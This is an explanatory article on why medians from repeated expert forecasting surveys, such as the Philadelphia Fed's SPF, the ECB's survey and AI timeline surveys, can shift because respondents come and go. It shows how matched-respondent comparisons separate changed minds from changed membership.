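# Comparing medians from changing expert panels across repeated forecasting surveys

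## Why can a survey median move when nobody has changed their mind?

The median answer to a repeated forecasting survey can move even if nobody has changed their mind, because some people drop out between surveys and others join. These surveys ask experts to predict things such as next year's inflation or the year in which machines will outdo people at every task. Many organisers repeat their questions at intervals and publish the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) each time. Journalists, officials and researchers then read these medians as a record of how expert opinion has changed, although the change may be only in who answered.

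In an invented example, five experts, A to E, each name the year in which they expect some AI milestone. When the organisers ask again a year later, A, B and C give the same answers as before, D and E do not respond, and two new experts, F and G, take part.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2030 |
| F | – | 2032 |
| B | 2035 | 2035 |
| G | – | 2038 |
| C | 2045 | 2045 |
| D | 2060 | – |
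| E | 2080 | – |
| **Median** | **2045** | **2035** |

Everyone who answered twice gave the same forecast both times, yet a headline saying that experts now expect the milestone ten years sooner would fit the published medians.

A *round*, or *wave*, is one administration of a repeated survey. When two rounds are compared, *stayers* are the people who answered both (here A, B and C), *leavers* answered only the earlier one, and *joiners* answered only the later one. The *full-sample change* is the median of everyone in the later round minus the median of everyone in the earlier round. Here it is 2035 − 2045, or ten years earlier. The *matched change* is the same difference computed from stayers alone, and it is zero here because the median of A, B and C is 2035 in both rounds. The *composition effect* is the part of the full-sample change that comes from who answered rather than from revised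 forecasts. In this example, it accounts for all ten years.

Changing membership can also make the full-sample median move in the opposite direction from a real revision. Suppose that A, B and C had grown more sceptical and each put the milestone ten years later, at 2040, 2045 and 2055, while F and G answered as before. The matched change is now ten years later. But the five answers in round 2 are 2032, 2038, 2040, 2045 and 2055, with a median of 2040, so the full-sample change is still five years earlier.

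### Panels and repeated cross-sections

How much a median can move without anyone changing their mind depends on the survey's design. A *panel* is a group of people who are asked again in later rounds. A *repeated cross-section* draws a new sample each round, with no plan to return to the same people, so almost everyone may be a leaver or a joiner.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), which began in 1968 and which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990, goes out every quarter to people who forecast the US economy for a living. It is a panel in which a confidential ID number marks each member's answers, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though members skip quarters and eventually leave. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, goes to researchers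 who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It is a repeated cross-section, with fresh invitations each time. For the 2024 round, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in any of six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys the same people about once a month. Its members are over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

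Using a panel does not solve the problem, because a panel's membership changes too. *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) illustrates this with a February 2008 press release on the SPF. The Philadelphia Fed reported a much weaker outlook "according to 50 forecasters", who projected current-quarter growth at an annual rate of 0.7%, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. The previous round had 48 participants, and only 42 people took part in both, so 6 forecasters had left and 8 had joined. In the extreme case, all 6 who left were optimists and all 8 who joined were pessimists. Since 42 forecasters stayed and the US economy was sliding into recession, much of the fall probably came from forecasters lowering their projections, but a reader of the release could not tell how much.

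As Engelberg and colleagues point out in a footnote, the Fed's staff noted in an early 2007 release that new panelists had lower inflation expectations than those who had taken part before, and that this change in the panel was one reason the long-term inflation forecast had fallen. That was a sensible way to report the change, but the 2008 release included no similar warning.

When an SPF member changes employer, the Fed has to judge whether the ID number should follow them, based on whether the forecasts represent the individual's beliefs or the firm's. A stayer in the data can therefore be a firm whose economist has changed.

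### What a median tells, and what it leaves out

The word "median" has two meanings in this field. Many surveys ask each respondent for probabilities, not just a single best guess. If expert C gives a 25% chance that the milestone arrives by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2070, then 2045 is C's *personal median*, because C thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as later. The *panel median* is the middle value when respondents' forecasts are sorted. If we treat the years in the table above as personal medians, the panel median of round 1 is 2045.

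The "median expert" is whoever gives the middle forecast when the forecasts are put in order. That was C in round 1 and B in round 2. Saying that "the median expert moved from 2045 to 2035" suggests that one person changed their mind, but neither B nor C did.

To produce ESPAI's best-known dates, AI Impacts fits a cumulative probability curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* lists median aggregation as a possible alternative to this method. The averaged curve's 50% year is not a panel median, though newspapers often call it one, and changes in panel membership can move it too.

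Organisers prefer medians because extreme answers have little effect on them. If E had answered 2500 instead of 2080 in round 1, the mean of the five answers would have risen from 2050 to 2134, but the median would have stayed at 2045. In AI surveys, some respondents think a milestone will take many centuries or will never come. An answer of "never" cannot be included in a mean, but it can be included in a median by ranking it last, because a median depends only on the order of the answers.

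Resistance to extreme answers does not protect a median from changes in panel membership, however. Engelberg and colleagues give an example with four forecasters. A and B have a personal median of 4% for next year's inflation, and C and D have 2%, so the average is 3%. One quarter later all four hold the same views, but D does not reply, and the average rises to 3.3%. If A had been missing instead, it would have fallen to 2.7%. The forecasters also differ in how unsure they are. A and C have an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of a person's probability distribution) of two percentage points, while B and D have a range of one. D's absence raises the average range from 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the panel appears to have become more worried about inflation and less certain about it.

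In the same example, the median moves three times as far as the average. The panel median of 4, 4, 2 and 2 is 3%, halfway between the two middle answers. Without D it rises to 4%, and without A it falls to 2%. When a panel splits evenly into two camps, the median falls between them, and one person's absence can shift it to either camp's answer.

A change of panel members can move the median more when answers are widely spread, and the median alone doesn't show that spread. Early in 2004, nearly all SPF forecasters had personal medians between 1% and 2% for inflation over the coming year, and the panel median was about 1.5%. Two years later the panel median was 2.6%, and individual answers ran from about 1.8% to 4.4%. Replacing a few members of the 2004 panel with similar forecasters could hardly have moved its median, because the new answers would have been close to the old ones. The same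 change to the 2006 panel could have moved its median much more.

Forecasts about AI look more like the SPF in 2006. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts into the uncertainty that each person expresses and the disagreement between people. Each accounted for roughly half. With that much disagreement, the median can depend a good deal on who responds.

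A median also doesn't show who revised their forecasts or by how much, even when the panel stays the same. If only C had revised, from 2045 to 2036, the round 1 median would have moved nine years earlier. If A had instead moved from 2030 to 2040 and E from 2080 to 2050, the median would not have changed despite these two large revisions.

### Revised beliefs and a changed population

People who quote a change in an expert median may want to know whether individual experts have revised their forecasts, or whether today's expert population thinks differently from the earlier one. The answers can differ, and a single published figure is not enough to answer both questions.

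The seven experts' answers are enough to settle the question about revision, since the stayers did not change theirs. Answering the question about the population requires knowing who belonged to the field at each date, whether or not they responded, and the survey results don't include that. If all seven opinions stay fixed, there are four possibilities.

| Who was in the field | Field's median at round 1 | Field's median at round 2 | Change |
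|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, both times; the survey reached a different five | 2038 | 2038 | none |
| F and G all along; D and E left the field | 2038 | 2035 | 3 years earlier |
| F and G entered; D and E remained but did not answer | 2045 | 2038 | 7 years earlier |
| F and G entered; D and E left the field | 2045 | 2035 | 10 years earlier |

The survey median is 2045 and then 2035 in every row. In the bottom row, that ten-year shift exactly matches the change in the field, while in the top row it results only from who happened to reply.

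The median forecast in a growing field can change simply because new people join. Suppose the original five, A to E, keep their forecasts, and five newcomers join who expect the milestone in 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2038. The median of the ten is halfway between 2035 and 2036, nine and a half years earlier than before. It is accurate to report that change, but it would be a mistake to write that researchers have brought their forecasts forward by nine and a half years. A minister who wants to know what people in the field now believe should use the new median, and has no reason to discount it merely because newcomers moved it.

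The two kinds of change invite different inferences. If people who used to say 2045 now say 2035, the natural explanation is that they saw something that surprised them. If the median falls because new people entered the field, the cause could be self-selection. A field that seems close to a breakthrough will tend to attract people who believe in the breakthrough, which can lower the median without anyone having learned anything. The newcomers might equally be better informed than the existing experts, having trained on more recent systems, and the median would be the same.

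The invented example assumes that nobody changed their mind, but a real survey could not confirm this for joiners because it has only one answer from each of them. F may have expected 2050 a year ago and since moved to 2032, and no round would have recorded the change. A matched change of zero shows only that the stayers did not change their forecasts.

Engelberg and colleagues call the full-sample change "ill-specified" because it compares two distinct groups of people. They would accept it as a measure of opinion in the wider profession only if the organisers drew panel members at random from a stable population and members' absences were unrelated to their views. They found no foundation for either assumption in the SPF. Their objection has less force against a survey like ESPAI, where each round starts from a list of published authors and is meant to describe a population. If the lists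 are comparable and those who reply resemble those who do not, the full-sample change can measure how opinion in that population has shifted, but it still cannot show whether individuals changed their minds.

AI Impacts claims in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it can "accurately report changes over time" because it has used almost entirely identical questions every year. Identical questions are necessary for that, but they don't keep the respondents the same. In reporting the 2023 round, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues are careful to compare surveys. Their 50% date for machines outperforming humans at every task is 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report for policymakers by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites this difference as evidence that expert forecasts "have shifted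 substantially", and the summary does not mention that the number of respondents had grown from 738 to 2,778 and the number of venues from two to six. Stein-Perlman and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and the new venues, so the wider recruitment may explain little of the 13 years. That supports reading them as a change in the field. But a repeated cross-section can't show how many individual researchers revised their forecasts, or by how much.

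*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed two groups of AI researchers in 2019, and the results differed on whether views had changed since the 2016 ESPAI survey. Researchers who had not answered ESPAI in 2016 held views similar to those of the people who had, which suggests that views in the field had hardly changed. Among the 2016 respondents who answered again, the combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved fourteen years later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was small and the shift was not statistically significant.

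## How much do forecasting panels change, and do leavers and joiners differ?

Changes in membership distort a survey median only if enough people join or leave and their forecasts differ consistently from everyone else's. The best evidence on both points comes from surveys of economic forecasters, some of which have tracked individual respondents for decades.

### How many people come and go

Engelberg and colleagues followed all 140 forecasters who gave the SPF a probability forecast for inflation between 1992 and 2006. On average, 33.7 people answered each quarterly survey. Of those, 9.8 had not answered the survey four quarters earlier, and 8.9 people who had answered that earlier survey did not answer the later one. Two surveys a year apart therefore include answers from 43 or 44 people, only about 25 of whom answered both.

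Some of these people had left for good and others had only skipped a survey. To measure skipping, Engelberg and colleagues looked at the quarters between each member's first and last answers. A member who answered one survey had an 83% chance of answering the next, compared with 50% for a member who missed one. The chances of answering the survey four quarters later were 83% and 46%.

Some SPF members must answer much more regularly than others. If everybody had an 83% chance of answering after a quarter they answered and a 50% chance after one they missed, then a year later those who had answered and those who had not would both have about a 75% chance of answering. The actual rates after a year are 83% and 46%, a wider gap than after one quarter. The SPF seems to have some regular respondents and some occasional ones, so the stayers in any comparison are disproportionately regulars.

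The 83% also excludes permanent departures. With those included, about 9 of 34 respondents are missing a year later, so the chance of finding the same person again is closer to 74%.

Over several years, a fixed group can disappear altogether. In a 2004 memo that Engelberg and colleagues cite, the SPF's staff acknowledged the problem of changing membership and considered setting up an "experimental panel" of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that nobody had answered all 22. That is about what would be expected from the 83% figure, since 0.83 to the 21st power is about 0.02, or fewer than one person out of 34.

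Retention varies a good deal across other surveys. Engelberg and colleagues give a rate of 85–90% for the World Economic Survey of CESifo, a research network based in Munich. They compare this with the SPF's 83%, but if the CESifo rate counts permanent departures, the difference is larger than it looks. Turnover was much higher in a survey of small and medium enterprises by the CBI, a British business lobby. Of the firms that answered at least one of its January, April and July 2009 rounds, 26% answered all three, 32% answered two and 42% answered only one. On average, about 60% of the respondents to one round also answered another given round, although the rounds were at most six months apart. Nobody can calculate a retention rate for the Duke/CFO survey of American finance chiefs, because respondents are anonymous even to the organisers.

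The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a quarterly survey of professional forecasters since 1999. By late 2014, 103 forecasters had taken part at least once, and an average round had about 60 (López-Pérez, 2015, *Weighted Averages of Individual Measures of Uncertainty*). Participation can drop abruptly. In the second quarter of 2005 the ECB received 49 probability forecasts for economic growth two years ahead, and the next quarter it received 35.

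### How long differences between forecasters last

Engelberg and colleagues tested whether the same people keep giving high or low forecasts by correlating each SPF member's answers with that member's earlier answers. They did this for the personal median and for the interquartile range, which measures how unsure a person is. They calculated each correlation twice, first from the raw numbers and then from each forecaster's rank within that quarter's panel.

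| Time between answers | Personal median, raw | Personal median, rank | Interquartile range, raw | Interquartile range, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| One year | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Two years | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Three years | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Four years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The ranks are the better guide to lasting differences between people. When inflation is high for two years running, everybody's forecasts tend to be high in both years, which by itself raises the raw correlation. Ranks remove this shared movement because they compare each person only with others in the same quarter.

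Forecasters who are unusually unsure stay that way for years. The correlation between forecasters' uncertainty in one survey and in a later one is barely lower after four years than after one. Differences in median forecasts last less well. A forecaster whose median inflation forecast is higher than others' will often still have a higher one a year later, but little of the difference is left after four years. Engelberg and colleagues conclude that forecasters differ permanently in how they form expectations. Their figures support this well for uncertainty but only weakly for the median forecast.

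Two SPF members differed consistently from 2000 to 2006. Forecaster 472 never spread probability over more than three of the form's ten inflation ranges, while forecaster 483 always used at least three and often used all ten. Forecaster 483 also nearly always expected higher inflation. In the first quarter of 2006, forecaster 483's median for that year's inflation was 3.5% and forecaster 472's was 2.5%. Of the 56 forecasts the survey requested from each, one left 14 blank and the other 18. When only one of them replied, the panel's results shifted slightly towards that person's usual forecasts.

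Research on the ECB's survey has found similar results. *Twenty years of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (de Vincent‑Humphreys, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies of the survey's data and reports that individual uncertainty is very persistent. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (2021) finds that the survey's forecasters differ substantially and persistently from one another in how uncertain they are and in how much they disagree with the rest of the panel.

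### Two releases from the Philadelphia Fed

Changes in panel membership can explain some movements in a median much more easily than others, as the Philadelphia Fed's early 2007 and early 2008 releases show.

The first release came out on 13 February 2007 and covered 49 forecasters, according to Central Banking's *Phil Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2007). Their median forecast for consumer price inflation over the next ten years was 2.35%. *Party Like It's 1999* (2007), by the blogger knzn, pointed out that the median had stayed between 2.45% and 2.55% since early 1999. In the release, the Fed's staff attributed part of the fall to new panelists with lower inflation expectations, while knzn guessed that the forecasters had come to share knzn's view of the Federal Reserve's chairman as tough on inflation. A fall of 0.1 or 0.2 points was notable in a series that had barely moved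 for eight years, and a handful of newcomers could have caused much of it.

The early 2008 release reported a much larger fall, of 1.5 points in forecast growth for the current quarter. Changes in membership would have lowered the median most if the 6 leavers had been the most optimistic panelists and the 8 joiners the most pessimistic. If the 42 stayers had kept their forecasts unchanged, the median would then have moved from between the 24th and 25th lowest of the stayers' forecasts to between the 17th and 18th, a drop of seven places. That drop could explain the whole fall only if forecasts near the middle of the panel were very far apart, so most of the fall probably came from stayers revising their forecasts.

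Reporters could not make this calculation from the headline numbers. AP's *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* presented the same release as reassuring because forecasters still expected growth of 0.7% in the first quarter and 1.3% in the second.

### Newcomers and people about to leave

No evidence suggests that the forecasters who join and leave the panel are a random selection. After talking to the Philadelphia Fed's staff, Engelberg and colleagues had the impression that recruitment depends on whom the staff consider suitable and who is willing to serve. When the panel gets small, the Fed invites forecasters it finds in professional directories and elsewhere, which probably explains jumps in participation in 1995 and 2005. The staff don't know why members skip surveys, but guess that workload and holidays are reasons.

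People who join through a haphazard process might still forecast much like everyone else. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, tested this on the 96 SPF surveys from 1991 to 2014. His definitions are narrower than the ones used so far. A newcomer is someone answering the SPF for the first time, and a departing forecaster is someone answering for the last time. Each survey had about 39 respondents on average, including 1.4 newcomers and 1.4 departing forecasters. That makes five or six newcomers a year, compared with the 9.8 people Engelberg and colleagues found who were present but had been absent a year earlier. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that a large share of those 9.8, perhaps half, were existing members returning.

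Clements used the regression

s<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + β d<sub>it</sub> + u<sub>it</sub>

Here s<sub>it</sub> is a score for forecaster i in survey t, such as the squared forecast error, and d<sub>it</sub> is 1 for a newcomer and 0 for anyone else. α<sub>t</sub> allows for some quarters being harder to forecast than others, and u<sub>it</sub> is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Without α<sub>t</sub>, newcomers who arrived in calm times would look more skilled than they were. If one newcomer arrives each quarter, β is the average gap between the newcomer's score and the mean score of the others. A second set of regressions compares departing forecasters with everyone else.

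Because the groups are so small, he also tested whether chance could explain the main accuracy results. He randomly assigned each quarter's actual scores to artificial respondents 1,000 times and counted how often this produced a gap as large as the real one.

His result on bias, measured as the outcome minus the forecast, is the most useful one for a median. Everyone in a given survey faces the same outcome, so a gap between two groups' average errors is the gap between their average forecasts with the sign reversed. His estimates translate as follows.

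| Forecast | Newcomers, compared with others | Departing forecasters, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.008 points lower | 0.036 points lower |
| GDP growth, four quarters ahead | 0.024 points lower | 0.027 points lower |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.001 points lower | 0.007 points higher |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.008 points lower | 0.019 points lower |

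All of these gaps are tiny. Only the largest, 0.036 points, is statistically significant, and only barely. With 1.4 departing forecasters among 39 respondents, a gap of that size would change the panel's average by about a thousandth of a point.

This is good evidence that newcomers to the SPF do not consistently pull its forecasts in one direction, but much weaker evidence about any single quarter. One group of recruits may expect less inflation than the existing panel, as the Fed's staff noticed in 2007, and another may expect more. These differences can cancel out in an average over 24 years, but they may still affect a press release's comparison of just two surveys.

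Newcomers differ more clearly in how uncertain they are. In first-quarter surveys, the variance of their probability forecasts for GDP growth was 0.67 higher than other forecasters', a gap about as large as the whole panel's average variance of 0.65. For inflation, the gap was widest in second-quarter surveys, at 0.43 compared with an average variance of 0.49. Recruiting many newcomers at once can therefore make a panel look less certain about the economy even if no existing member has become less certain.

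The differences in accuracy are less consistent. Departing forecasters' squared errors for current-quarter GDP growth were about 50% larger than average, while newcomers did no worse than anyone else. Both groups scored worse on the probability forecasts for inflation in several quarters of the year. Much of the evidence on inflation weakened when Clements added a separate constant for each forecaster, so that the model compared people's first or last answers with their own other answers. That result matters for studying whether forecasters learn on the job, but the estimates without those constants are the relevant ones for comparing two medians, because it makes no difference to that comparison whether newcomers are inexperienced or just a different kind of forecaster.

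### Forecasters who stay away when the outlook is uncertain

Clements did not test the members who skip a survey and come back, although they account for much of the turnover from one quarter to the next. Their absences could also be related to their beliefs. A forecast probably takes more work when the outlook is unclear, so some people may skip surveys at those times.

*Does Uncertainty Affect Participation in the European Central Bank's Survey* (López-Pérez, 2016) describes two approaches, the first a time-series analysis of participation and measures of uncertainty. The journal version, *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey* (2016), reports that non-response rises when the economy becomes more uncertain, and that the effect is statistically and economically significant. Forecasters who are themselves less certain also seem less likely to reply. López-Pérez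 concludes that it may be wrong to treat the missing answers as *missing at random*, which would mean that forecasters with similar recorded traits and past answers hold similar views whether or not they reply.

If he is right, the survey understates uncertainty. Central Banking's *Overconfident forecasters may be ‘overrepresented’ in ECB survey* names the same risk in its title. The absentees may also be people the ECB would particularly want to hear from, because earlier research that López-Pérez cites found that the forecasters in this survey who allowed for more extreme outcomes tended to perform better.

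Researchers cannot observe what absent forecasters believe at the time, so they have to infer it from what those forecasters reported in other rounds. The finding also concerns how uncertain the absentees are, which need not affect the median forecast. In the SPF data, forecasters who were less certain about inflation tended to expect higher inflation, but Engelberg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18, or a rank correlation of 0.14. If the same held in Europe, losing the least certain forecasters would lower the median inflation forecast slightly.

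The American panel also shrank as the financial crisis deepened. The SPF had 50 respondents in the first quarter of 2008 and 43 a year later, when respondents expected output to contract at an annual rate of 5.2%, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). This fits López-Pérez's explanation, but two surveys are only weak evidence for it.

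Changes in panel membership have a large effect on measured uncertainty in the ECB's survey. López-Pérez calculated quarterly changes in average uncertainty for all respondents and for stayers alone, and the correlation between the two series was only 0.50 to 0.71, depending on the variable and forecast horizon. Between 2002 and 2007, average uncertainty about inflation and unemployment clearly fell among stayers but showed little or no decline across all respondents.

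*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) is about combining the individual probability forecasts in the ECB's survey into a single inflation forecast. This is difficult because contributors skip rounds and sometimes return after long gaps. Standard pooling methods assume a fixed set of contributors. If these methods are applied mechanically to a changing set, the combined forecast can move when no new information has arrived.

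The ECB still describes each round by comparing it with the last. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, the ECB (2026) stated that expectations for headline inflation in 2026, 2027 and the longer term had not changed since the previous round.

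## How can changed minds be separated from changed membership?

The simplest way to keep turnover out of a comparison is to include only people who answered both rounds. Engelberg and colleagues recommend the resulting figure, the matched change, as the simplest option for anyone who insists on a single number, because it compares the same people in both rounds.

To calculate the matched change, an analyst uses ID numbers to find the people who answered the question in both rounds, then subtracts the median of their earlier answers from the median of their later ones. Anyone can do this for the SPF and the ECB's survey, but not for an anonymous survey such as Duke/CFO. The first two publish individual answers under ID numbers, as *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) explains.

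The question also has to mean the same thing in both surveys. A forecast of when machines will outdo people at every task concerns the same event whenever it is made. But inflation "over the coming year" refers to a different year in each annual round, so a forecaster's answer can change even if their view of any particular year has not.

### Splitting the change into three parts

The matched change also makes it possible to work out how much of a published change came from turnover. Let M₁ and M₂ be the medians of everyone in the earlier and later rounds, and let S₁ and S₂ be the medians of the stayers alone. Then

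M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + (M₂ − S₂) − (M₁ − S₁)

This holds exactly for any set of answers, because S₁ and S₂ cancel on the right-hand side. The first term, S₂ − S₁, is the matched change, or *revision*. The *joiner effect*, M₂ − S₂, is how far the joiners pull the later median away from the stayers' median. The *leaver effect*, −(M₁ − S₁), has a minus sign because people who raised the earlier median lower the result by leaving. The joiner and leaver effects add up to the composition effect.

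In the example with seven experts, the stayers A, B and C had a median of 2035 in both surveys, while the full panel's median went from 2045 to 2035. The table breaks down that change and the change in the variant where A, B and C each moved their forecasts ten years later. Negative numbers mean earlier dates.

| Part | Nobody revises | A, B and C each move ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | 0 | +10 |
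| Joiner effect | 0 | −5 |
| Leaver effect | −10 | −10 |
| **Full-sample change** | **−10** | **−5** |

When nobody revises, the whole ten-year fall comes from D and E leaving. F and G do not change the median because their answers, 2032 and 2038, are on either side of the stayers' median.

F and G give the same answers in both columns, but the joiner effect is −5 in the second because the stayers' median has moved to 2045, and both joiners are now below it. A joiner effect therefore describes how the joiners compare with the stayers, and it can change when only the stayers revise their answers.

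The split also depends on the order of the steps. The formula removes the leavers, lets the stayers revise and then adds the joiners. An analyst could instead start by replacing D and E with F and G while keeping the stayers' old answers, which moves the median from 2045 to 2035. The stayers' revisions then move it to 2040. The total is still −5, but membership now accounts for −10 and revision for +5. The formula's version is easier to interpret because its revision term is the change in the stayers' own median, whereas the other version relies on a median that mixes the stayers' old answers with the joiners' new ones.

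An organiser could make this calculation possible without releasing individual forecasts. In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed published the medians for all participants in each of two rounds. If it had also published the medians for the 42 people who answered both rounds, readers could have seen how much of the fall in forecast growth came from turnover.

### Why a mean is easier to split than a median

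With means, the effect of leavers or joiners depends only on their share of the respondents and how far their average is from the stayers' average. In round 1 of the example, the stayers' mean is about 2036.7 and the leavers' mean is 2070. The leavers are two-fifths of the respondents, so they raise the overall mean by two-fifths of the gap, or 13.3 years, to 2050. In round 2, the joiners' mean is 2035, which lowers the overall mean by two-fifths of 1.7 years, or about 0.7, to 2036. The mean therefore falls by 14 years between rounds, 13.3 because of the leavers and 0.7 because of the joiners.

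No such rule works for medians. In round 1, the stayers' median is 2035 and the leavers' is 2070. Weighting them by three-fifths and two-fifths gives 2049, but the median of all five answers is 2045. Other weights would not help. If C had answered 2055 instead of 2045, both groups' medians and shares would be unchanged, but the median of all five would be 2055. The full median depends on the order of the two groups' answers when combined, which cannot be worked out from the groups' separate medians.

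Organisers who want to separate changed minds cleanly from changed membership can report the share of respondents who expect the milestone by a fixed date. In the example, the share expecting it by 2040 rises from 40% in round 1 to 80% in round 2. Among the stayers, it is two-thirds in both rounds. The departure of D and E, who did not expect the milestone by 2040, accounts for about 27 of the 40 percentage points, and the arrival of F and G, who did, accounts for the other 13.

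### The change in the median is not the median change

Even among stayers, a change in the median can mislead about what most of them did. Suppose three experts answer both rounds.

| Expert | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2030 | 2041 | 11 years later |
| Y | 2040 | 2035 | 5 years earlier |
| Z | 2060 | 2055 | 5 years earlier |
| **Median** | **2040** | **2041** | **5 years earlier** |

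The median forecast moved one year later, although two of the three experts moved their forecasts five years earlier. The matched change is therefore +1, while the median of the individual revisions is −5. Both are correct, because the first measures how far the middle of the group moved and the second measures how far the typical member moved. With means, the two figures always agree, and here both are a third of a year later.

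A report on changed minds should therefore show the individual revisions. For a large panel, an organiser could give the median revision and the shares of repeat respondents whose forecasts moved earlier, moved later or did not change. Answers of "never" can be included by ranking a move from 2060 to "never" as the largest possible delay and counting "never" in both rounds as no revision.

Engelberg and colleagues plot each forecaster's personal median against their interquartile range, with an arrow from the forecaster's position in one round to their position in the next. One chart covers forecasts of US economic growth in 2001 from the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September. Nearly everyone lowered their forecast, but some became less certain and others more certain. Another chart covers inflation forecasts for 2006 before and after Ben Bernanke's nomination to chair the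 Federal Reserve in October 2005. Most forecasters raised their medians, by widely varying amounts, and uncertainty rose for some and fell for others. Average uncertainty alone would have hidden these opposite changes.

Engelberg and colleagues urged the Philadelphia Fed to include such charts in its quarterly reports. Arrows work only for two rounds at a time, so for longer periods Engelberg and colleagues list an individual's forecasts in full. These lists show, for example, that between the first and second quarters of 2006, forecaster 472's median for that year's inflation rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, while forecaster 483's answers did not change. Forecaster 472 remained certain that inflation in 2007 would be between 1% and 3%, and so evidently expected the rise to be temporary. The full lists are a lot to read, since 140 people answered the survey at some point between 1992 and 2006.

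### Does it make a difference in practice?

Engelberg and colleagues compared matched and full-sample changes in the SPF's inflation forecasts for 1992 to 2006. They used each year's first-quarter survey, in which members forecast inflation for that year, and calculated the change from the previous year's first-quarter survey both ways, which gave fourteen comparisons.

The matched and full-sample changes were almost identical for the panel median of forecasters' personal medians. They differed noticeably in some years for the median interquartile range, the measure of uncertainty. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, uncertainty fell in the matched series but rose in the full-sample series.

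Uncertainty was probably more vulnerable to turnover for two reasons. First, turnover matters more when there is little real change to measure. The median interquartile range never changed by more than about 0.3 percentage points from one year to the next, so replacing a few confident forecasters with cautious ones could reverse the sign of the change. The panel's median inflation forecast moved much further at times, rising 1.1 points in the two years to early 2006.

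Forecasters' uncertainty depends heavily on who they are, while their median forecasts respond more to news that everybody sees. If an oil shock leads the whole panel to raise its inflation forecasts, almost any 25 of its members will show roughly the same increase.

Engelberg and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers not to use aggregate series to study how expectations evolve. They conclude that changing membership is always a serious problem in principle and often in practice, and they extend the warning to panels outside economics, such as the climate scientists who write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They also cite an older objection by the economists Michael Keane and David Runkle that would apply even if membership stayed the same. Forecasters have different information, so the average of their forecasts need not match what anyone would expect from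 any single set of information.

Clements and colleagues' own result for the median forecast is a reason to keep the aggregate series. Anyone tracking inflation expectations from year to year would have reached nearly the same conclusions from the published SPF medians as from matched respondents. The full-sample median also includes newcomers and uses more people, about 34 instead of 25. Clements and colleagues accept that a mean or median may be enough for studies that need only a consensus forecast, though not for studies of how individuals form their views.

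The evidence from Europe is mixed. *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (Abel, Rich and colleagues, 2015) found that uncertainty in the ECB's survey tends to rise when the economy weakens and had increased at every forecast horizon since 2007. Abel, Rich and colleagues report that these results are robust to changes in who responded. According to López-Pérez, they checked this by repeating the analysis without people who had answered fewer than 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 times. He objects that the remaining forecasters still skip different rounds, so turnover can affect the results.

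A large, lasting rise in uncertainty, such as the one after 2007, can still be clear despite membership changes that would distort a comparison of two neighbouring quarters. López-Pérez (2014), in *Measures of Macroeconomic Uncertainty for the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that forecasters joining and leaving the panel could even reverse the direction of change in measured uncertainty.

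The case for keeping aggregate medians is therefore good for large movements in central forecasts and weak for small ones. When the central forecast for ten-year inflation fell slightly in early 2007, for example, the Fed's staff partly attributed the fall to newcomers. The SPF result also may not apply to AI timelines, where experts' forecasts are much further apart. LEAP can provide matched figures for AI forecasts because it returns to the same people. Organisers with such data should publish both the aggregate and matched changes, since they can't know that turnover made no difference without calculating the matched change.

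### Linking matched changes over many rounds

A matched comparison over a long series can be left with few or no respondents, as the SPF's staff found when they looked for forecasters who had never missed a survey. Even two rounds may share few respondents if they are far apart.

One solution is to match forecasters across consecutive rounds only, then link the changes. For each round of the ECB's survey, López-Pérez selected the forecasters who had also answered the previous one and calculated the percentage change in their average uncertainty. He applied these changes in sequence to an index starting at 100. A forecaster needed to answer only two consecutive rounds to contribute. The same method works for forecast dates if the analyst adds the matched changes in years instead of compounding percentage changes.

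Statistical agencies build some price indices this way. A direct index compares today's prices with those of a base period using the same basket of goods, which grows less like what people buy over time. A chained index compares each month with the one before, using up-to-date spending, and multiplies the monthly changes together. It represents current purchases better, but its result can differ from that of a direct comparison between the first and last months. Economists call this difference *chain drift* (Cage, *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*).

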